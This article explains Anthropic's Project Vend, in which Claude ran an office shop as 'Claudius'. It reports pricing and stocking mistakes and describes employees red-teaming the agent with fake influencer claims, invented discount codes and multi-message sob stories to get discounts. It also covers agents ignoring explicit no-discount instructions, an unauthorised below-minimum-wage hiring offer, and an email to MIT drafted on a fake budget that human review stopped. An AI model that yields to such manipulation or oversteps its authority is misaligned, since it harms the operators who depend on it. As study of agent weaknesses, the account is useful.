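# Business mistakes by Claudius, the Claude-run shop in Anthropic's Project Vend

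## The shop, the agent and the two phases

Project Vend is an experiment in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The shop lost money over about a month in spring 2025. TIME reported that its net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to customers who argued for them, ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, and for a time told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems, kept the shop open for the rest of the year with newer Claude models, more tools and stricter procedures. Ordinary trading improved a good deal, but customers could still trick Claudius.

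The shop grew out of a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper by the founders of Andon Labs, described a simulated vending machine business that tested whether a large language model (an AI system, like Claude, that reads and writes text) can stay on course through a long job made up of easy steps. The simulation was also meant to measure how well a model acquires money, since many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous require that ability. Axel Backlund said on *Autonomous Organizations*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Andon Labs had considered online shops, but a badly run website gets no visitors, whereas people walk past a vending machine however badly its owner manages it. Lukas Petersson recalled suggesting a real machine to Anthropic during a meeting about other work, and Anthropic agreed at once.

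### The shop and its instructions

The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's account of the first run, includes part of the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anyone talks to it. According to the prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, and its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The machine held about 10 products per slot and the storeroom about 30 of each product, and Claudius was not to order far more than that. Andon Labs would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free.

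Anthropic also told Claudius that it didn't have to stick to the usual office snacks and drinks, which left it free to sell things like metal cubes. The published part of the prompt has no rule on discounts, no minimum profit per item and no warning that customers might lie.

Customers often lied to Claudius. Most were Anthropic employees, who started trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. Some of these attempts were jokes, and some were useful as red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines at several companies, that there were usually several such attempts a day at each site.

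The two founders disagreed on the podcast about how unrepresentative this makes the shop. Petersson thought a shop inside an AI company was probably less realistic than the simulation, because ordinary buyers at an unmarked machine wouldn't know that an AI was running it. Backlund replied that people will try to mess with any AI agent they can chat with. A discount that a prankster spent an afternoon extracting is weak evidence of how an AI would run an ordinary shop. The disagreement matters less for the prices that Claudius quoted without looking up the cost, because nobody had to trick it into doing that.

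Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and Claudius believed it was using email when its messages were going through Slack, a workplace chat application. Anthropic later called these parts of the arrangement "somewhat deceptive".

### The agent and its tools

In the first run, Claudius was Claude Sonnet 3.7, a general-purpose model that Anthropic gave a separate name mainly to distinguish it from Claude in normal use. The program around the model enabled it to run the shop. Backlund and Petersson define an agent as a computer program that allows a language model to take actions autonomously to complete a task. In its simplest form, the program is a loop in which the model reads the goal and the recent history, chooses a tool, receives the result and chooses again.

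An agent's scaffolding is everything around the model: the instructions, tools, notes and any procedures the agent has to follow. A shop can lose money because the model has poor judgment or because the scaffolding never gave it the relevant fact, and the two problems need different remedies. After the first run, Anthropic thought that many of the mistakes very likely came from too little scaffolding, and expected better models to help as well. It did not train a special shopkeeping model for either run. It also added no new defences against manipulation for the second, according to its report *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025).

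In phase one Claudius had five means of running the business:

- **Web search**, for researching products and finding suppliers.
- **An email tool**, for contacting wholesalers and asking Andon Labs for physical labour. It was a simulation and could not send real email.
- **Notes**, where Claudius could store information such as the current balance and the projected cash flow and look it up later.
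- **Slack**, where customers asked for products and reported delays, and where Claudius answered them.
- **Control of the checkout**, so that it could change the price of anything on sale.

The agent needed notes because a language model can take only a limited amount of text, its context window, into account at one time. A month of customer chats, search results and orders would not fit into the window of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Once an agreement from two weeks earlier has dropped out of the window, the model has no access to it unless it wrote the agreement down and then opens the note. In most runs of the simulation, Backlund and Petersson gave the agent only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history at each step, along with three kinds of storage for everything else.

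Stored notes help an agent only if it consults them. In the simulated business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, wrote itself a long summary every day and never retrieved one. Backlund and Petersson also found no clear link between when the context window filled up and when a run went wrong, so forgetting can be only part of the explanation for an agent's errors. Anthropic named learning and memory as substantial difficulties in the first phase of the real shop. Petersson said on the podcast that Andon Labs upgraded the memory system to give the agent some background on the person it was chatting with. This was partly because staff had come to treat the shopkeeper as a running joke, and it was more fun if it remembered them.

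### From request to sale

A special order began when an employee asked on Slack for something the shop did not have. Claudius decided on its own whether to stock it. If it agreed, it searched the web for a supplier, chose how many to buy and quoted a price, also on its own. It then tried to place the order, and from that point it depended on people.

Claudius could not buy anything without a human. In phase one its orders went to Andon Labs, acting as its wholesaler, and human staff handled every purchase. In phase two Anthropic gave Claudius a web browser but deliberately withheld access to any payment interface, so it always had to check with a human before buying. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* also describes people reviewing purchase requests and stepping in when the agent got stuck. Backlund called the review of big purchases very lenient. As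 an example of what Andon Labs would stop, he gave a ten-inch titanium cube for something like $6,000, which an agent would order only if someone had badly manipulated it. Human review did not protect the shop from ordinary bad business decisions. TIME reported that Claudius ordered about 40 tungsten cubes in phase one and sold most of them at a loss.

When the goods arrived, a person put them in the fridge or the baskets, and Andon Labs charged for the labour. Claudius set the price on the checkout system. The customer got a message, came to the kitchen, took the item and paid. Card payments appeared in what Claudius saw as its bank account, which Backlund said was an entry in Andon Labs' own database. Claudius also took payments through Venmo, an American payment app.

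Whether a sale made money depended on the price the shop set. This is usually measured by the margin, which is the price minus the cost, divided by the price. If the shop buys an item for $1 and sells it for $2, the margin is 50%, while buying it for $2 and selling it for $1 gives a margin of minus 100%. A small positive margin may still not be enough, because the shop also has to pay an hourly fee for restocking.

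### Two phases and a newsroom

The main events all fall within 2025:

- **February:** Backlund and Petersson published the *Vending-Bench* simulation.
- **March and April:** Claudius ran the San Francisco shop on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth covers 13 March to 17 April, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. This is phase one.
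- **27 June:** Anthropic published its report on phase one.
- **Later in the year:** In phase two, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then on Sonnet 4.5. San Francisco got a second machine, and Claudius opened shops in Anthropic's New York and London offices. Two more agents joined it: Seymour Cash, a chief executive placed over Claudius, and Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise.
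- **28 August:** Andon Labs published its safety report. One of the sites in it already had a chief-executive agent above two agents that handled daily operations.
- **From mid-November:** Anthropic lent Claudius to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal for three weeks.
- **18 December:** Anthropic published its report on phase two.

The newsroom trial tested both set-ups with people who did not work for Anthropic. Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine by hand and logged its contents, described a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to its side and a touch-screen kiosk. It had no locks or sensors, and payment relied on the honour system. For about the first week, Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7, as in phase one. Then Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. Nearly 70 journalists had access to the chat, and they talked both versions into giving the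 goods away.

"Phase one" and "phase two" are convenient labels for parts of one continuous project. Anthropic writes that there is no completely clean line between them, because it kept changing the set-up throughout. Andon Labs had already improved the tools by the time the June report came out, and Anthropic later plotted the shop's weekly profits and losses from March to December on a single chart, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes. It is hard to tell which change caused which result, because models, tools, instructions and locations all changed within a few months, often in overlapping steps, and nobody ran a version of the shop in which only one of them changed. Even the newsroom trial, the closest thing to a direct comparison, changed the model and added a chief executive at the same time, and by then the customers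 had already had a week of practice.

### What Claudius did well in phase one

Anthropic wrote in June that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but it said the agent was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also kept track of its stock and reordered items that ran low.

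Claudius responded to what customers wanted, sometimes too readily. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a surprisingly heavy metal, as a joke. Others joined in, and Claudius was soon taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items". Another employee suggested that it take pre-orders for unusual products instead of just answering requests about what to stock, so Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. The employee's suggestion was sensible, since a shop that collects orders first is less likely to be left with goods that nobody buys.

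Although Claudius gave away a tungsten cube for free, it refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making dangerous substances. Daniel Freeman, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, told TIME that people had tried and failed to buy methamphetamine from it.

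## Pricing: metal cubes sold below cost

In phase one, Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and so sold most of its tungsten cubes at a loss. Before quoting a price for a special order, it needed to add up the supplier's price, delivery, and a share of the hourly fee that Andon Labs charged for restocking, then add a margin. It also had trouble taking competing prices and demand into account. It charged $3.00 for a drink that staff could take for free from the next fridge, and it raised a price because of high demand only once.

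Anthropic had intended Claudius to research costs before setting prices. In Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, Claudius asks wholesalers what Swedish candy costs, then sets its own price, and orders only after the customer agrees. It quoted prices for the metal cubes without doing this research.

### How the cubes lost money

The craze for tungsten cubes began when an engineer jokingly asked for a one-inch cube, according to Lewis-Kraus's 2026 New Yorker article *What Is Claude?*. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that at some point it becomes funny for lots of people to order them from an AI that controls a refrigerator.

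Claudius quoted prices for metal items without doing any research. Anthropic attributed this to Claudius's zeal to respond to customers' enthusiasm, and added that some of these items could have had a high margin. Cube prices also fluctuated widely, according to Lewis-Kraus, and poor stock management made the orders harder to fill.

Then Claudius bought about 40 tungsten cubes. This was only about a third over the guideline of 30 per product, but it was a large risk for a shop worth about $900. On The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson described a similar lack of caution at one of Andon Labs' real shops, where the agent had about $1,600 and tried to buy five items at about $500 each. The purchase failed for lack of money, so the agent bought three and was left with about $100.

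The cube purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value. AI Weirdness' *When a chatbot runs your store*, a blog post from late 2025, describes Anthropic's chart as showing a steady decline from $1,000, a slow recovery from $850 to $900, and a sharp drop to $750 at the time of the cubes. This fits Lewis-Kraus's report that the shop lost 17% of its net worth on a single day in April. The shop ended the month a little over $200 down, so a $150 drop would account for most of the loss.

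Anthropic attributed the drop to the purchase of cubes that Claudius was then going to sell for less than it had paid, while Lewis-Kraus describes an inadvertent "fire sale". A shop that spends $500 on stock has $500 more in goods, so it loses money only when it sells them too cheaply. The two accounts are consistent if customers already had their quotes when Claudius placed the order, or if the chart valued the cubes at their selling price, and in either case the loss came from the low prices.

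It is harder to say how much of the loss came from bad quotes, because customers were also using discount codes and Claudius gave at least one cube away. In June Anthropic blamed Claudius's lack of research, but in December it wrote that mischievous employees had goaded Claudius into selling cubes at a substantial loss. Both explanations could be true, perhaps of different cubes. The lack of research is more worrying for an ordinary shop run by such an agent, because a customer could get a price below cost just by asking.

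### Stocking the cubes was reasonable

Selling metal cubes in an office snack shop was a reasonable choice, even though the cubes became the best-known mistake of Project Vend. Claudius was free to go beyond snacks, and the cubes were popular and sold. TIME reported that they ended up as paperweights across the office.

In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with the founders of Andon Labs, Petersson said that they had wanted Claudius to behave like an entrepreneur, who might wait to see whether five other people wanted a product before stocking it. Instead it behaved like an assistant and did whatever people asked. That was a poor way to choose stock for most one-off requests, but the metal cubes would have passed even the stricter test, because plenty of other people asked for them.

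In phase two, the shop made a profit on some types of tungsten cube, so at least some customers were willing to pay more than the cubes cost. The earlier sales below cost were weak evidence of this, because people may have wanted the cubes only because they were cheap. Someone buying a cube as a joke is less likely to pay $60 for it than $30.

The reason Claudius guessed at prices is less certain. Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to immediately give people what they asked for. The set-up probably also contributed. Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs had not designed the shop for special orders. It expected Claudius to choose snacks, see which sold best, and try new ones. An agent that misprices a snack can correct the price after buying a box and selling a few. But a customer placing a special order wants a price before the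 shop has bought anything, and the published part of Claudius's instructions did not require it to look up the cost first.

### A worked example

Anthropic has not published what the cubes cost, so the numbers in this example are invented. A customer asks for a one-inch tungsten cube. Claudius guesses at a price of $35, which the customer accepts. The supplier turns out to charge $40 per cube plus $5 each for delivery. Andon Labs charges $30 to unpack and shelve a batch of 10, which adds $3 per cube. The full cost is $48, so Claudius loses $13 on each sale.

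If Claudius does the research first, it finds the $48 cost before it quotes a price. For a 20% margin, which is a share of the price, it divides the cost by one minus the margin and charges $48 ÷ 0.8 = $60. (Adding 20% to the cost gives only $57.60, a margin of about 17%.) Claudius also finds the supplier's delivery time and tells the customer to expect the cube in two weeks.

| Per cube (invented numbers) | Guessed quote | Researched quote |
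|---|---|---|
| Price to the customer | $35 | $60 |
| Supplier's price | $40 | $40 |
| Delivery | $5 | $5 |
| Labour | $3 | $3 |
| Full cost | $48 | $48 |
| Profit or loss | –$13 | +$12 |
| Margin | –37% | 20% |

The customer may well refuse to pay $60, but then the shop earns nothing, which is still $13 better than selling the cube for $35. If all 10 cubes sell, the shop loses $130 at the guessed price and earns $120 at the researched price.

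### Coke Zero and Sumo Citrus

Knowing its costs would not have prevented all of Claudius's pricing mistakes. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00, which may have been well above cost, beside an employee fridge that held the same drink for free. Anthropic wrote that Claudius did not change course after a customer explained the problem.

Claudius could research other shops' prices online, but it depended on customers to tell it what was in the office fridge. In this case it had the information and did not act on it. Lowering the price of Coke Zero would hardly have helped, since staff could still get it free from the fridge. Claudius probably should have stopped selling it and used the slot for something they could not get free.

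Claudius raised only one price because of high demand, that of Sumo Citrus, a large mandarin, which went from $2.50 to $2.95 (an 18% increase). This was a sound decision, and it shows that Claudius could notice strong demand and act on it, but it didn't do so routinely. The surge in orders for tungsten cubes was a much better reason to raise a price than the demand for fruit, yet by Anthropic's count none of the changes in cube prices was a response to high demand.

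### The remedies in phase two

For phase two, Anthropic changed the inventory system to reduce the risk of selling stock at a loss. Claudius could now always see how much it had paid for each item. Before that, it might have had to find the figure in a note or an old message, and it could easily set a price without looking.

Seeing the purchase cost in the inventory helps with goods the shop already owns, but a cube that a customer has just requested has no purchase cost yet. Anthropic therefore prompted Claudius to always double-check the price and delivery time with its research tools when someone asked for a new product. It could look up both on suppliers' sites with its new web browser. Anthropic said that in phase one Claudius had been "blurting out" low prices and over-optimistic delivery times.

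Neither remedy guarantees that the price covers the full cost. In the invented example, an agent given a purchase cost of $40 might charge $45, for an apparent profit of $5. Delivery and labour add another $8, so the sale would lose $3.

Seymour Cash, the chief-executive agent, sent Claudius a message forbidding any price with a margin under 50%, which means charging at least twice the cost, or $96 for the $48 cube. That margin leaves plenty of room for costs the agent has forgotten, but it could also drive away customers who would have paid $60. The rule also depended on Seymour Cash to enforce it, and Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius could often persuade it to make an exception by describing a customer's difficult situation.

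Backlund also described a change to how Claudius handled conversations. In phase one, a single agent might have 10 Slack threads open at once and had to switch between different products, suppliers and orders. In phase two, several branches of the same agent worked in parallel, each with the context of its own thread, and shared some memory. Andon Labs made the change mainly to improve the customer experience. It may also have helped with pricing, since an agent is less likely to lose track of a supplier's price when it is handling only one order.

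The required check made quotes higher and waits longer, and Anthropic considered both more realistic. The company said Claudius had become much better at setting reasonable prices that preserved a profit margin, as long as customers dealt with it in good faith. Anthropic also counted the required procedures among its most effective changes. Newer models probably helped too. Backlund gave no figures, but he said in the 2026 interview that Claudius, by then on the latest Sonnet model, was generally better at not quoting prices that were too low, and so had less need of a boss to watch its margins.

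### Cubes, stress balls and hats

The shop still sold tungsten cubes in phase two, and it made money on some types but not all. Anthropic credits Clothius, the merchandise agent, and says making a profit became "markedly easier" once Andon Labs could etch logos onto the tungsten itself. The Decoder made the broader claim that the cubes became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser engraving machine.

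The etching machine makes the cubes a weaker test of whether the agents had learned to set prices. Etching in-house presumably lowered the cost of each cube, which can turn a loss into a profit without a price increase. Andon Labs bought the machine, and Anthropic does not mention any charge to the shop for it. If the shop paid nothing towards it, the profit on the cubes looks better than it would in an independent business.

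Clothius did better with other merchandise. Andon Labs added Clothius because branded and custom goods had become one of the most common kinds of request, and gave it tools to put a customer's image on an object and order the result. Most of what it made was clothing, but its most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it. The Decoder put the stress ball's margin at over 40%, based on Anthropic's chart of the 15 best-selling products.

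Custom goods are easier to sell at a profit than Coke Zero because employees can't get them free from the fridge next door. Anthropic's staff may also have had few other ways to get them. Lewis-Kraus, who first visited in May 2025, reported that the company banned nearly all branded merchandise for security reasons. Anthropic thought Clothius succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate from that of Claudius, which could focus on food and drink.

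The shop sold hats with its own brand, "Vendings and Stuff", at a loss. The Decoder reported a loss of 50% per hat. On the usual definition of margin, that is like buying a hat for $15 and selling it for $10. There is no sign that the agents planned to sell the hats cheaply as advertising, as many companies do, and Anthropic wrote that it was "not entirely sure why" the hats were so cheap.

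## Choosing stock and making deals: good offers ignored, bad ones accepted

In phase one, a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that Americans can buy online for $15. According to Anthropic, Claudius said only that it would "keep [the user's] request in mind for future inventory decisions". The sale would have made a profit of $85 before delivery and labour, about 40% of what the shop lost that month. In later runs, Claudius and similar agents made the opposite mistake by pursuing deals that a shopkeeper should have turned down, including a bet on the price of onions and an attempt to license algorithms from a university.

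### The Irn-Bru offer

Claudius had the tools to take the offer. It needed to notice that the customer had named a price, compare that price with what the drink cost, accept the offer, and ask Andon Labs to order a six-pack. Finding a seller should have been easy, since Claudius quickly found two sellers of Chocomel when someone asked for it.

The order also carried little risk. A six-pack would have fitted in one slot of the machine, and the buyer was already waiting. The shop would have made money unless delivery and labour came to more than $85. The customer may have been joking or testing Claudius, since they could have ordered Irn-Bru themselves for $15, but Claudius could have protected the shop by asking for the $100 in advance.

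The reply suggests that Claudius took the message for an ordinary stocking suggestion. A shopkeeper can reasonably set such suggestions aside until more people ask, but not when one customer offers nearly seven times the cost. The promise to keep the request in mind also meant little unless Claudius wrote a note and later read it.

Claudius may often have answered customers without comparing the price with the cost, which would explain both why it didn't sell the Irn-Bru and why it sold metal cubes at a loss. This is a simpler explanation than Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which Anthropic suspects is behind many of the mistakes. That training doesn't explain the Irn-Bru case very well, since an overly obliging shopkeeper would have promised to get the drink.

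Anthropic says Claudius missed many lucrative opportunities but describes only the one involving Irn-Bru, so it is impossible to tell how much the shop lost by missing them.

### The onion contract

In phase two, a product engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor Seymour Cash saw a problem. Cash drew up terms, which Anthropic published, for 400 lb of onions (about 180 kg) at $0.65 per lb, or $260 in total.

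Under these terms the engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier in January. If they cost more than $260, the shop would pay the engineer the difference. If they cost less, the engineer would pay the difference to the shop. The prices in the first column below are examples:

| January price per lb | Engineer pays the supplier | Settlement | Engineer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | Engineer pays the shop $60 | $260 |
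| $0.65 | $260 | None | $260 |
| $0.80 | $320 | Shop pays the engineer $60 | $260 |
| $1.30 | $520 | Shop pays the engineer $260 | $260 |

The engineer would have had a guaranteed price, and the shop would have taken on all the risk without charging for it. The shop would have been betting that the price of onions would fall, without ever owning or delivering any. It would have gained $4 for every cent the price was below $0.65 and lost $4 for every cent above. It could have gained at most $260, if onions became free, but there was no limit on what it could lose.

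Cash got $0.65 by taking the midpoint of one supplier's range, $0.50 to $0.80, which is not a forecast of the January price. A customer who knew anything about the onion market could have taken advantage of this. If the guess had been right on average, the shop would still only have broken even. Cash had told Claudius not to accept margins under 50%, which would have meant charging at least $1.30 per lb on an ordinary sale of onions that cost $0.65 per lb.

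Anthropic does not explain this failure, but it says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same model. A second opinion from the same model is less likely to catch a mistake than one from a reviewer with different blind spots. The engineer also presented the contract as a new kind of business, and Cash called it "brilliant" and suggested the shop use the same approach for other bulk goods.

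The price and delivery check that Anthropic added in phase two wouldn't have helped much here, since Cash looked up suppliers' prices before proposing the terms. Anthropic doesn't mention any procedure for asking whether a deal was legal, how much the shop could lose, or why an office snack shop would want it.

### Whether the contract was illegal

Another staff member then told the agents that the contract would break the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958. Cash apologised for "the initial overreach" and cancelled the plan. Anthropic also wrote in its account that the law bans contracts of this kind, but the text of the law is narrower.

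The Act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, the official edition of this part of US law, bans contracts for the sale of onions for future delivery made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade". Breaking it is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $5,000. Under the definitions that apply to the Act, also published by govinfo, a board of trade is an organised exchange or other trading facility, and a trading facility is a system where multiple participants can accept one another's bids and offers. A system doesn't count as a trading facility merely because two parties can use it to negotiate a deal by exchanging messages, which is what the engineer and the agents were doing on Slack.

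The history of the law also suggests that Congress was concerned with exchanges. In 1955 two traders gained control of nearly all the onions in Chicago, then drove the price down and made millions from onion futures while many farmers went bankrupt. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where they traded, challenged the ban in court. In *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Tieken* (1959), Judge Huffman described the exchange as a board of trade within the meaning of the Act. *Hold the Onions, Please!* (Grinder and Cooper, 2021), a history of onion futures, also says that the Act banned them from organised exchanges.

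So the Onion Futures Act probably did not ban a private contract between an engineer and an office shop. But the contract may still have been illegal under separate US rules on swaps, which are contracts that transfer the risk of a price change without transferring the goods. It looks like a swap because the two sides would only have paid each other the difference in price.

Cancelling was right in any case, since the shop had no reason to gamble on onions. But Cash cancelled because a staff member said the contract was illegal, and Anthropic doesn't mention either agent checking this. The agents had accepted one employee's bad idea and then another's doubtful legal claim, and it turned out well because the second employee was trying to help.

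### A security guard and gold bars

Claudius was also too quick to make a deal when a member of Anthropic's Education team reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of finding out who they were. It then offered the employee $10 an hour to be its security officer.

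Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's legal minimum. Claudius dropped the idea, saying it would have needed the CEO's approval anyway. The plan also made little commercial sense, because a guard paid $10 an hour would have to prevent more than $10 of theft every hour, which seems unlikely at a small office fridge. Claudius could have first asked Andon Labs to compare the stock with the sales records to find out how much was going missing.

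Anthropic staff also tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below their market value, which would have let them resell the bars at a profit. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone succeeded. Gold would have been particularly bad to underprice because it has a public market price and is easy to resell. Unlike someone who buys a cheap tungsten cube as a joke and may not want a second one, a buyer of discounted gold has a reason to keep ordering for as long as the shop has money.

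### The email to MIT

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes an agent that pursued business far outside a vending machine's scope. A customer pretended to have a $1 million budget and asked for new algorithms for processing human language. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.0, drafted an email to MIT's computer science laboratory about licensing its research. The email was never sent because it failed human review.

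In the draft, the agent called the business a "B2B services company" and said it was developing an "algorithm sourcing service". It mentioned a client, asked for a consultation and said it was ready to move quickly. On The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson remembered the email as a request to restock a vending machine with algorithms on a $1 million budget. The published draft mentions neither the machine nor the budget, so someone at MIT could have taken it for a serious inquiry.

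The agent might have been Claudius, but Andon Labs doesn't identify the site. The email uses the name "Vendings and Stuff", which Claudius chose for its business, but an agent running on an OpenAI model also uses that name elsewhere in the report.

A broker can earn a commission without buying any stock, but this agent had no expertise in the product, and Andon Labs doesn't describe any attempt to check that the customer had the money. The agent was ready to contact a university about a very implausible $1 million, although Claudius had passed up a fairly plausible $100 in phase one.

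The agents at a site with its own chief-executive agent were similarly enthusiastic when a customer suggested selling gym membership cards. The operations agent said it would research a partnership with a San Francisco gym, and predicted more than $500 a month "with zero risk". The chief executive replied that this would transform the "empire". Selling gym passes to office workers is more sensible than selling them algorithms, and passes don't spoil or take up space. But the agents predicted the income before they had found out what the passes cost or how many people wanted them. Andon Labs does not say what came of the plan.

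Backlund said on the podcast that he would start human review with outgoing emails, and that he also wanted someone to look at the kinds of deals an agent was trying to make. Such a check can stop an embarrassing email, but it can't save a missed sale like the Irn-Bru, because the reviewer sees only the actions an agent proposes.

### Spending almost everything at once

Even a good purchase can harm a shop if it uses up the money needed for everything else. Petersson's example was an agent that had $1,600 and could not afford five $500 items, so it bought three for about $1,500. Petersson could not remember what the items were and did not name the site or the model.

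The failed purchase should have warned the agent that money was short, but it then bought three, as many as it could still afford, spending roughly 94% of its cash on one product. If they sold slowly, the shop would struggle to restock its snacks or pay for labour. The purchase would have been more reasonable if customers had already paid for the items, but Petersson didn't mention any advance payments and called it a "super, super bad decision".

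Backlund thought this was a general weakness. He said that models don't seem to have a notion of saving resources for later, and that an agent with $1,000 tends to spend it all now. When the host asked whether every model did this to the same extent, Petersson said they had not tested all of them in real shops. The founders' remarks are good evidence that the problem existed, but they don't show how common it was or whether Claudius had it.

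Seymour Cash, which was supposed to improve the shop's financial discipline, made an arithmetic mistake in one of its progress reports. It gave the quarterly revenue target as $15,000 and the revenue so far as $2,649.20, then said that the remaining gap was $12,287.25. The correct figure is $12,350.80, only about $64 more. A calculator tool, or totals supplied by the accounting system, would have prevented the error.

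### What improved in phase two

Claudius got better at finding and buying items in phase two. Anthropic reports that it did this reliably when customers dealt with it in good faith. Besides the web browser, it had a customer relationship management system to keep track of customers, suppliers and orders. It could also set itself reminders and send payment links, so that customers paid before it placed an order.

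These changes would probably have helped with the Irn-Bru offer. The required research would have turned up the $15 price, a payment link would have shown whether the customer was serious, and a reminder would have helped Claudius keep its promise to bear the request in mind. Taking payment first also makes the shop less likely to run out of money over a single order.

There is less evidence that Claudius became better at recognising a good opportunity by itself. Anthropic and Andon Labs decided on two of the biggest expansions in phase two, custom merchandise and the shops in New York and London, in response to staff demand. An employee also had to step in over both the onion contract and the security job during that phase. Claudius later ordered a PlayStation and a live fish in the newsroom trial.

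Andon Labs found that agents did better when someone reminded them of the profit goal and told them to consider whether a plan was feasible. This suggests that the models could often judge a deal sensibly when prompted. Anthropic could have had another customer offer $100 for a $15 drink to test whether Claudius had learned to do this unprompted, but it does not report such a test.

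## Discounts, free items and refunds

Customers could often persuade Claudius to lower even a sensible price. In phase one, it created discount codes for people who asked, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away items including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. In phase two, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of the shop's finances. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

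### How customers got their discounts

Claudius gave discount codes to people who were already in its Slack channel and wanted something, whereas shops usually offer them to attract people who wouldn't otherwise buy. In Anthropic's video, transcribed by Learning Library, an employee describes persuading Claudius that they were the company's "preeminent legal influencer" and getting a code that gave their followers 10% off. When someone bought something expensive and mentioned the code, Claudius gave the employee a free tungsten cube. Other staff then said they were influencers too, or found other ways to get coupons.

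Employees also made up their own discount codes, according to Lewis-Kraus, and one of them got 100% off. A normal online checkout rejects any code that isn't on its list, but Claudius seems to have accepted some codes just because a customer said they were valid.

Anthropic wrote that Claudius let many people use discount codes to reduce a price after it had quoted one. If the customer had already accepted the quote, the reduction gained the shop nothing. On a special order, the reduction could do more harm, because the shop might already have committed to buying the goods.

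Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told CBS News that one member of the team got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had already promised a discount. That is about as much as the shop lost in all of phase one. The claim was plausible because Claudius had promised a lot of discounts, and it might have had no record of the earlier conversation. The customer records it got in phase two should have made such claims easier to check.

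On The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson said Claudius usually resisted well-known tricks, such as a story about a kidnapped grandmother, but gave a free bag of crisps to someone who claimed to be poor and to have lost their food stamps. Backlund thought the length of the conversation mattered most. He said Claudius was pretty good at resisting one or two messages but always ended up believing someone who built up a story over ten or more. So a developer who tested such an agent by asking once for a discount would probably get a refusal, and could easily conclude that the problem was solved.

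### The employee discount

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When an employee questioned this, given that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", Claudius called it an excellent point and said its customer base presented "both opportunities and challenges". After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering the codes again.

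Anthropic gives the return of the discount codes as an example of Claudius failing to learn reliably from its mistakes. Forgetting may explain some of this. But Claudius brought the codes back because employees pressed it to, and it may have ended them for the same reason. It agreed with an employee who wanted fewer discounts and then with the much larger number who wanted more.

A firm rule against discounts in Claudius's instructions might not have been enough either. Andon Labs found that the agents running its machines commonly gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to.

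The discount was expensive because it came entirely out of the shop's profit. Suppose that an item costs the shop $10 and sells for $20, which is a margin of 50%:

| Discount | Customer pays | Profit or loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | +$10 | 50% |
| 10% | $18 | +$8 | 44% |
| 25% | $15 | +$5 | 33% |
| 50% | $10 | $0 | 0% |
| 100% | $0 | –$10 | None |

At a 50% margin, taking a quarter off the price halves the profit on each item, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. If the margin is *m* and the discount is *d*, the profit left is *m* – *d* as a share of the original price. A discount equal to the margin removes the profit, and a larger one causes a loss. The invented $60 tungsten cube from earlier cost $48 and had a 20% margin, so the 25% employee discount would have cut its price to $45, which is $3 below cost.

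Giving the cube away would have lost the shop $48, equal to the profit on four cubes sold at full price. The free cube for the "legal influencer" was a very generous kind of commission. If the purchase that earned it had a 50% margin before the 10% discount, the item would have needed a list price of $120 for its profit to cover the cube's $48 cost.

An employee discount can make sense in a shop with plenty of other customers who pay full price. This shop had few other customers, so the discount was close to a general price cut of 25%. Claudius could have kept the discount and raised its list prices by a third, listing an item at $26.67 to sell it for $20. Staff would still have had a nominal discount, and the shop would have kept its margin. Anthropic doesn't mention Claudius doing this.

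### Seymour Cash, the chief executive

Petersson told Latent Space that he and Backlund wanted a second agent because Claudius wasn't really prioritising the shop's finances and tended to say yes when people asked for free items. They prompted the new agent very hard to be capitalistic and always put profit first. On the earlier podcast, Backlund had described a chief-executive agent, without naming it, whose prompt told it to build a vending empire and be an "evil, super efficient CEO".

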